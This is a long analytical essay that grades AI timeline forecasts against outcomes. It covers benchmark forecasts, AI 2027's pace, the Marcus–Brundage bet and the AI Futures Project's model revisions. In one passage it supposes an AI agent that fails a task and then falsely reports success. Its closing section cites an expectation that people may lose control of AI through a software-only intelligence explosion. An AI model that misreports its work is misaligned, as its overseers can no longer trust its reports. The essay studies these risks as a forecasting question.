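| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
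| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $105 billion by August 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

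FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. According to Murphy and colleagues, a panel of experts forecast what share of the problems AI would solve. The middle half of the panel's median forecast for the end of 2025 ran from 23% to 41%, and the actual result fell just inside that range. For the end of 2030 the range was 52% to 93%, and AI passed 93% more than four years early. One mathematician on the panel had doubted that language models would ever be good at complex math.

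In a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior in AI, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the 40.7% that Epoch AI reports. The median forecast of the fifteen people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was too high, at 66%. LEAP's panelists may have forecast lower scores than the survey's respondents partly because they saw a best score of 19%, while the survey's reference figure was 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

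Todd's account mostly agrees with LEAP's data. One exception is his own FrontierMath forecast, which he gives as 32% by the end of 2026 and calls more optimistic than most. LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, but not 2026, and its median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025. Todd probably meant the end of 2025 as well.

He also writes that most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached this in April. According to LEAP, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8. That exceeded the public's median forecast of three hours but not the experts' or superforecasters' medians.

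The panel still forecast too slow a rise in the time horizon, from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR later reported, the horizon would reach around 7.5 hours by then. METR's longest horizon from November converts to somewhere between four and nine hours at 80% success, a range that includes Todd's prediction of six hours.

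The question about work hours is weaker evidence than it looks. LEAP showed its panelists a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, and most expected it to double to about 4% in a year. A later revision of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. AI use grew by about 40% from that revised baseline, so the panelists underestimated the level of use but arguably overestimated its growth.

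The 421 survey participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. Their outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, instead of about $6.4 billion, can't explain the miss, because even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 is the main one he thinks he may have set too high.

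Todd attributes his underestimates of AI progress to two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a gain of only two points may soon be followed by much larger ones.

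He had argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred supports his own view. But he published the forecasts he got wrong, and most of the outcomes he reports are easy to check.

### AI 2027 against its own schedule

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They added in July that newer data put it at about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70–90%.

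The multiplier compares how long an advance took with how long the scenario allowed for it. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months. On this simple calculation the pace was:

2 months ÷ 6 months ≈ 0.33

AI companies' revenue has exceeded AI 2027's predictions. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Todd reports, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario. But scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose less than predicted. They were forecast to go from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and reached only 74.5%.

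The final percentage depends on the authors' own choices. For METR's 80% time horizon, they calculated a pace of 1.04 against a typical path from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 against the curve they had published, which contained an error. A critic could fairly hold them to the published curve. They also chose how to combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They made the lower figure their headline, which counts in their favor. Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies partly on the authors' range of 70–90%, so his verdict isn't an independent check.

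Here is where each pace would lead if it had applied since April 2025 and continued to the end of the story:

| Pace | Superhuman coder (March 2027 in the story) | Superintelligence (December 2027 in the story) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 75% | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 90% | May 2027 | March 2028 |

Even in the slowest row, the superhuman coder arrives well before the 2025 median forecasts of Lifland (2030) and FutureSearch (2033). So the scenario's early chapters have been somewhat too fast, but its schedule has matched events better than those forecasts would suggest.

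The right-hand column is much less certain because it assumes that AI will speed up research as much as in the story, only later, and almost none of the graded predictions test that. In February the authors also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, which would put the progression from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage

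On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

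A panel of judges will decide the bet. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it, as long as the judges think AI could do it at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems won't count. The bet excludes robotics. The judges haven't ruled on anything yet, so the right-hand column gives only the evidence available in late 2026.

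| Task | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh, and summarize it accurately | Visual perception is still a weak point |
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot and characters | Metaculus gave 99% for a similar task before 2030 |
| Write newspaper-quality biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Hallucination is less common but persists |
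| Learn almost any new video game within hours | GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3's small games, which are simpler than commercial ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Same problem as with biographies |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Models can do very long coding tasks, but often fail |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books almost unaided | Depends largely on the judges' taste |
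| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost unaided | Depends largely on the judges' taste |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries almost unaided | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, if the judges accept mathematics |
| Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Metaculus gave 90% for this before 2030; the test is 20 papers out of 20 |

Marcus wrote in August 2026 that AI had met essentially none of these challenges. That assessment already looked harsh for the proofs and the novels, and it became harder to defend after the solution of Navier–Stokes the next month. Marcus may well still win. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage has to win all eight remaining tasks. Even if he had a 90% chance on each and the outcomes were independent, his chance of winning all eight would be only 43%.

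A win for Marcus would be decent evidence against AGI by the end of 2027, since both men agreed that eight successes would strongly suggest AGI. But it would be weak evidence about whether AI can automate AI research, which doesn't require some of the tasks in the bet, such as writing screenplays.

### Predictions about mathematics and a plateau

Skeptics were most clearly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict anything like the breakthroughs that followed, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

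Many others shared Marcus's doubts. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and questions that needed a new idea. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Assuming the same chance each year, that forecast implies about a 6% chance by September 2026. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%.

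Lunt's predictions are for the end of 2027, so all the outcomes could still change, but several predictions already look likely to prove right or wrong. If mathematics counts as science, the prediction that AI would produce no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident has failed. Lunt also expected broad agreement that language models were reaching a plateau, but there was none in late 2026, with METR measuring a doubling of time horizons every few months.

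Other predictions on the list have held up. Lunt expected AI to stay on task much longer without supervision, especially when the work was well specified, and to gain more from better memory, reasoning and agency than from raw intelligence. The first has clearly happened. As an example of the second, GPT-5.6 Sol's game scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Lunt also predicted that models would still make mistakes no five-year-old would make, which is harder to grade. In late 2026 the best models could answer nearly all of Google's easy questions, but did not get them right every time.

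### What the skeptics got right

In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* how he offered to bet against this and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus was right. AI Forecast Ledger also lists OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. Of the five predictions the site had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad came true. But the site collects the most publicized predictions, so its low success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

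Agents were indeed unreliable in 2025. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (March 2026) reports that models can now "sort of" use a computer, which they previously could not. On a web search test, older models were overconfident at every confidence level, while GPT-5.4 was underconfident and was right 75% of the time when it reported 25% confidence. Underconfidence is less misleading than overconfidence, but users still can't tell which answers to trust.

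AI 2027 made the same prediction, though, so agents' failures in 2025 don't favor the skeptics over the scenario. They are mainly evidence against the claims of company leaders who promised more.

The skeptics had a more useful success in predicting how far the new reasoning models' abilities would spread. Companies trained these models on math and code, where a computer can check the answer, and many enthusiasts hoped they would also get better at messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that this mostly did not happen during 2025. Marcus had made nearly the same argument about synthetic data that spring. He was also right to distrust the 2023 promises that hallucinations would soon disappear.

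Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little immediate effect on total employment and output. Todd agrees that neither had changed much by October 2026. This fits the view that automating jobs is much harder than passing tests, but it fits AI 2027 just as well, because the scenario's takeoff happens inside one company before most of the economy has had time to adjust.

Some skeptical judgments were correct when people made them but didn't stay correct. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks this was probably true at the time but no longer is. On August 20, 2026, AI systems held first, fourth and fifth place in a Metaculus forecasting contest. He was wrong to suspect that the weakness was inherent to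 language models, since a year of improvement removed most of it.

### From benchmark scores to the date of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's settled questions and their views on any of the threats to humanity by 2100 that it examined. That result concerns risk rather than the date of AGI, but in the survey of 421 people, those who expected AGI early and those who expected it late also did about equally well.

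One reason is that a forecast of when AGI will arrive also depends on how strongly benchmark progress indicates that AGI is near. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, about what the median LEAP expert's answers imply, and then benchmark scores improve much faster than they expected. If such progress is three times as likely when AGI is coming by 2031 as when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises the 8% to 21%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, because the tests leave out most of what a job requires, the chance rises only to 9%. Two people can therefore admit the same mistake about FrontierMath and still honestly disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

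The mistakes should still matter to anyone who predicted a late date because they expected slow progress. A forecaster who expected AGI around 2050, partly because they thought AI would need until 2040 to solve a famous mathematical problem, now needs another reason for that date. The record is also more direct evidence about the superhuman coder than about AGI, because coding tasks resemble the benchmarks much more than management or medicine does.

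Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics, geopolitics and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that they are much harder to predict than technology. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was mostly right about technology, including chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and agents, but mostly wrong about politics, geopolitics and culture. If Nardo is right, a good record on capabilities helps little in judging whether governments or companies will deliberately slow AI down, a possibility the authors set aside in their November 2026 forecast.

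## How the authors answered their critics and revised their forecasts

In 2025, the authors moved their forecasts to later dates, mostly because they corrected their model, and in 2026 they moved them earlier, mostly because of new measurements. They also changed their headline milestone, so some adjacent rows of this table are not comparable.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons |
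|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, roughly TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | Original forecasts |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, model errors and METR's developer trial |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | A rebuilt model, and slower progress than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
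| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

These changes are small compared with earlier ones. According to a history the AI Futures Project compiled, Kokotajlo's AGI median was around 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 the next year, after badly underestimating how fast AI would improve on two benchmarks, and kept moving it earlier until the scenario came out.

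### Errors that critics found

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the scenario's timelines model. In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project rejected most of the criticisms but thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes. According to the response, fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out moved the median for the superhuman coder in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029.

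This is the clearest case of outside critics changing a forecast. The errors affected Lifland's own forecast less because he had never fully trusted the model. Its output for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he had forecast 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In July he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers. The critics' successful objections were about the model's mathematics, not whether language models can reason.

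### The rebuilt model

On December 30, 2025, the authors published a new model, which covers the automation of coding, then of research taste, and then AI improving itself. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if the growth of time horizons accelerates, and in September 2028 if it stays steady. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the gap of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 to four changes.

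| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates of its inputs, mainly for time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Less speedup from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | About 1 year later |

The two-year change corrected a basic oversight. In the old model, an AI that doubled the speed of research also permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency, as if ideas never got harder to find. AI in the old model also sped up research substantially before it reached the level of a superhuman coder. If a superhuman coder would make research four times as fast, an AI halfway there already made it twice as fast. The new model used a much smaller speedup for the halfway AI. About half of that reduction came from fixing a bug and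 the rest from a more cautious assumption.

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from new measurements of 80% time horizons, which had grown more slowly than Lifland's median inputs implied. The authors moved their dates mainly because they had found faults in their own reasoning, so the later dates were not much evidence that AI progress was slowing down.

An intelligence explosion is also less likely in the rebuilt model. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only better research taste drives it. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take under ten months in the old model and six and a half years in the new one. More computing power would shorten the six and a half years, and in 38% of the new model's simulations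 the doublings still got faster.

Several newspapers then reported that the authors had pushed back their AGI forecasts. *The Guardian* wrote in its headline that a leading expert "delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The newspapers compared old modal years with new medians, and they treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, though the site used Lifland's inputs by default. The AI Futures Project published a correction and switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs. But the newspapers were right about the direction. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half.

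### Whether the skeptics moved any dates

The objections about hallucination and the limits of language models did not affect the authors' dates, and neither is among the reasons they gave for their revisions. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he was very unimpressed by such arguments, because the past decade had been "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome".

He made two exceptions, continual learning and data efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given number of examples. He would not have been surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level in either. But he doubted that AI research requires them. A model that learns slowly from each example could learn from the combined experience of all its copies in use. Regular updates to its weights and a large store of files could make up for its lack of lasting memory.

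That is a reasonable argument for not waiting until every limitation is gone, but it doesn't help much in predicting dates. Past limitations took very different amounts of time to overcome, and if automated research turned out to need continual learning, waiting even two years for it would matter to a forecast of 2027.

The authors came closest to accepting a skeptical argument when Lifland adjusted the new model's forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He did so mainly because of unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data where synthetic data is unreliable. Marcus had made a similar complaint about synthetic data. Doubts about scaling also contributed to Kokotajlo's earlier move from 2027 to 2028, in February 2025. He credited his colleagues' "benchmarks plus gaps" argument, but thought he found it convincing partly because the gains from training on ever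 more text had slowed.

### The exchange with Narayanan and Kapoor

The authors engaged more closely with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out the same month as AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Scott Alexander and the rest of the team replied in mid-2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

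Much of the argument was about how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, because institutions are wary of methods they can't inspect. A newer tool for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

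Alexander and his colleagues replied that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. They argued that doctors don't wait for their hospital to buy a system, citing a study in which 76% had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Their scenario also requires rapid adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day the model finishes training, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't hold back a Superhuman AI Researcher. Slow adoption could still delay AI that masters other professions, if learning them requires years of use in hospitals and courts.

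Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that there is a limit to how fast AI can learn in the real world. A chess program can play itself millions of times in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The reply points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, and concludes that the limit must come from AI's poor data efficiency, which could improve. LeCun uses the same example to argue that language models lack something fundamental. The example shows that much faster learning is possible, but not how soon AI will achieve it.

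One of their disagreements can already be partly checked. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can forecast. Alexander and his colleagues saw no reason why human forecasters should already be at that limit, since superforecasters had surpassed the pundits of the 1980s. By August 2026 an AI system was leading a Metaculus contest. This doesn't refute the prediction, which covers teams of trained people with software to help them, but it makes the prediction much harder to defend.

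#### Common ground

At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future but found none. Carlini then drafted a joint article for both teams, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published on November 12, 2025. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Both teams thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 team only barely agreed, since Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

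Both teams also agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It might get distracted, fail, and then falsely report success. Rare errors of this kind are hard to eliminate. The AI 2027 team thought developers would plausibly fix them within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

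Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland took unreliability seriously but didn't think it had to delay automated research. The joint article says that AI will be useful wherever a person can reasonably check its work, which includes much of programming.

A year later, some of the shared predictions looked too cautious. Both teams had thought that a single AI might master the existing benchmarks, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra came close to mastering ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. Both teams had also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, but that prediction failed within a year, at least in mathematics.

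The main disagreement was over what happens once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory, because it needs a long cycle of use and correction in the real world. But Asterisk quotes them admitting that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development should therefore matter to them too.

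### Earlier dates in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. METR had updated its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

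Kokotajlo also shortened his forecast because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, a reason that is harder to measure. The AI Futures Project reports that he had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of work, and now thought one year would be enough. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings of the time horizon, or a little over six months at his new pace. By this rough calculation, about a third of his shift came from a changed judgment about what the job requires.

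The August update tried to depend less on that judgment. Lifland and colleagues added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that the part of the uplift above one doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, d the doubling time and A the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, the wait is

d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. The table holds his other two estimates fixed.

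| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR trial that probably understates uplift | April 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | September 2027 |

The full model, which also lets AI speed up its own development, gave similar dates whether it used uplift, time horizons or company revenue. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, and he put the arrival of the Automated Coder in November 2027. But the authors chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project admits that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs.

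They also clarified whether their forecasts allow for delays such as government intervention. Some of them had been forecasting what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, while their written materials implied that they allowed for such delays. Since August, they have all assumed in their forecasts that AI progresses as fast as technology allows.

### From METR's assessment to a 1.7-fold speedup

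METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, and the authors responded five days later. They took METR's main estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup and, following METR's guess, credited AI with 80% of the increase, which gives a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Splitting the acceleration on a logarithmic scale also gives about 1.7 (1.9 to the power of 0.8). METR's own uncertainty affects the result much more. At the ends of METR's range for the total speedup, 1.3 and 3, AI's part would be 1.24 and 2.6. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold speedup, its part would be 1.45.

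AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But in August the authors had judged that reality was lagging behind the scenario, and AI's effect on research had been one of the measures furthest behind.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
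| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's uplift per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the authors' model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

All of them concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030, so his forecast moved at least two years earlier in three months.

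The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks because most of them depend on METR's findings, Anthropic's figures or staff reports of their own productivity. If Anthropic's recent acceleration was partly temporary, several of the dates would be too early. The authors say they published quickly because of the urgency and that their modeling may contain errors, but they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

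### What the model's miss means

Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at under 4%. Either the model was badly wrong about how much AI would help, or METR's estimate is too high.

Someone who fully trusted the model should doubt METR's estimate. They would start with a 4% chance that the true speedup is at least 1.7. To raise that chance to 50%, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely under a speedup that large as under a smaller one. If it were five times as likely, the chance would rise only to 17%. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 suggests that its evidence is far too weak to overcome such a low starting probability.

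The authors sensibly concluded that their model deserved much less trust than that, which also weakens its new estimate of February 2027. To get that date, they kept the model's structure and selected a rare group of simulations in which AI already had an unusually large effect. In a typical simulation from that group, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026.

The evidence on that point is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers, and METR's assessment was less favorable to AI working alone. When the authors also required simulations to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, so the February date is not very stable.

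The estimate of AI's early effect on research was also the main thing the authors had changed in December 2025. Lowering it accounted for two of the five years by which they had delayed their forecast for the superhuman coder, and now it seemed they had lowered it too far. The correction for diminishing returns was still right in principle. But small differences in this estimate move the forecast by years, and hardly anyone had measured the effect inside a leading company before METR's assessment. A later measurement could move the dates just as far in the other direction. The authors looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

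### Responses to the November forecast

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research group Forethought, thought METR's findings justified much earlier dates for automated AI research but only a moderate increase in the chance of an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labor, the labor produces more research, and the research produces better AI.

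Davidson thinks the evidence that better AI provides more labor is now much stronger, but it is less clear that more labor will keep producing more research. Some economists hold a strict version of the objection that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit research, and a twofold speedup without such a shortage rules that version out. But the shortage could still appear at a threefold or tenfold speedup, which Davidson had always found more plausible. This uncertainty affects the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI more than the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, as does Tadepalli's objection that METR's report contains no evidence about other professions.

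Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the authors were right to move their dates earlier, but he would have moved them somewhat less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He said he would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

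Mowshowitz also asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them this, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months. The question is a little unfair, since companies have reasons to exaggerate and an outside assessment is more credible than their own claims. But it suggests that some of November's large shift was a delayed reaction to older news.

### The discussion with Ege Erdil

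Later that month Kokotajlo discussed the forecast with Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. They disagreed mainly about the likelihood of a software-only singularity. In this feedback loop, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, until perhaps ten years of progress takes six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

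Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace, whereas METR estimated a twofold speedup at Anthropic. Kokotajlo expects the loop to strengthen once AI does all the research, probably in 2027 but perhaps not until 2028 or 2029. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't show that the loop would continue that far before it fades. A twofold speedup is consistent with both views, because even a loop that later fades could begin with one.

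Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on. Both said their probabilities were not hugely different and that even Erdil's is high enough to require a serious plan. Raising a 20% chance to 50% takes evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Another year of measurements like METR's could provide that, or push Kokotajlo's estimate down toward Erdil's. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.
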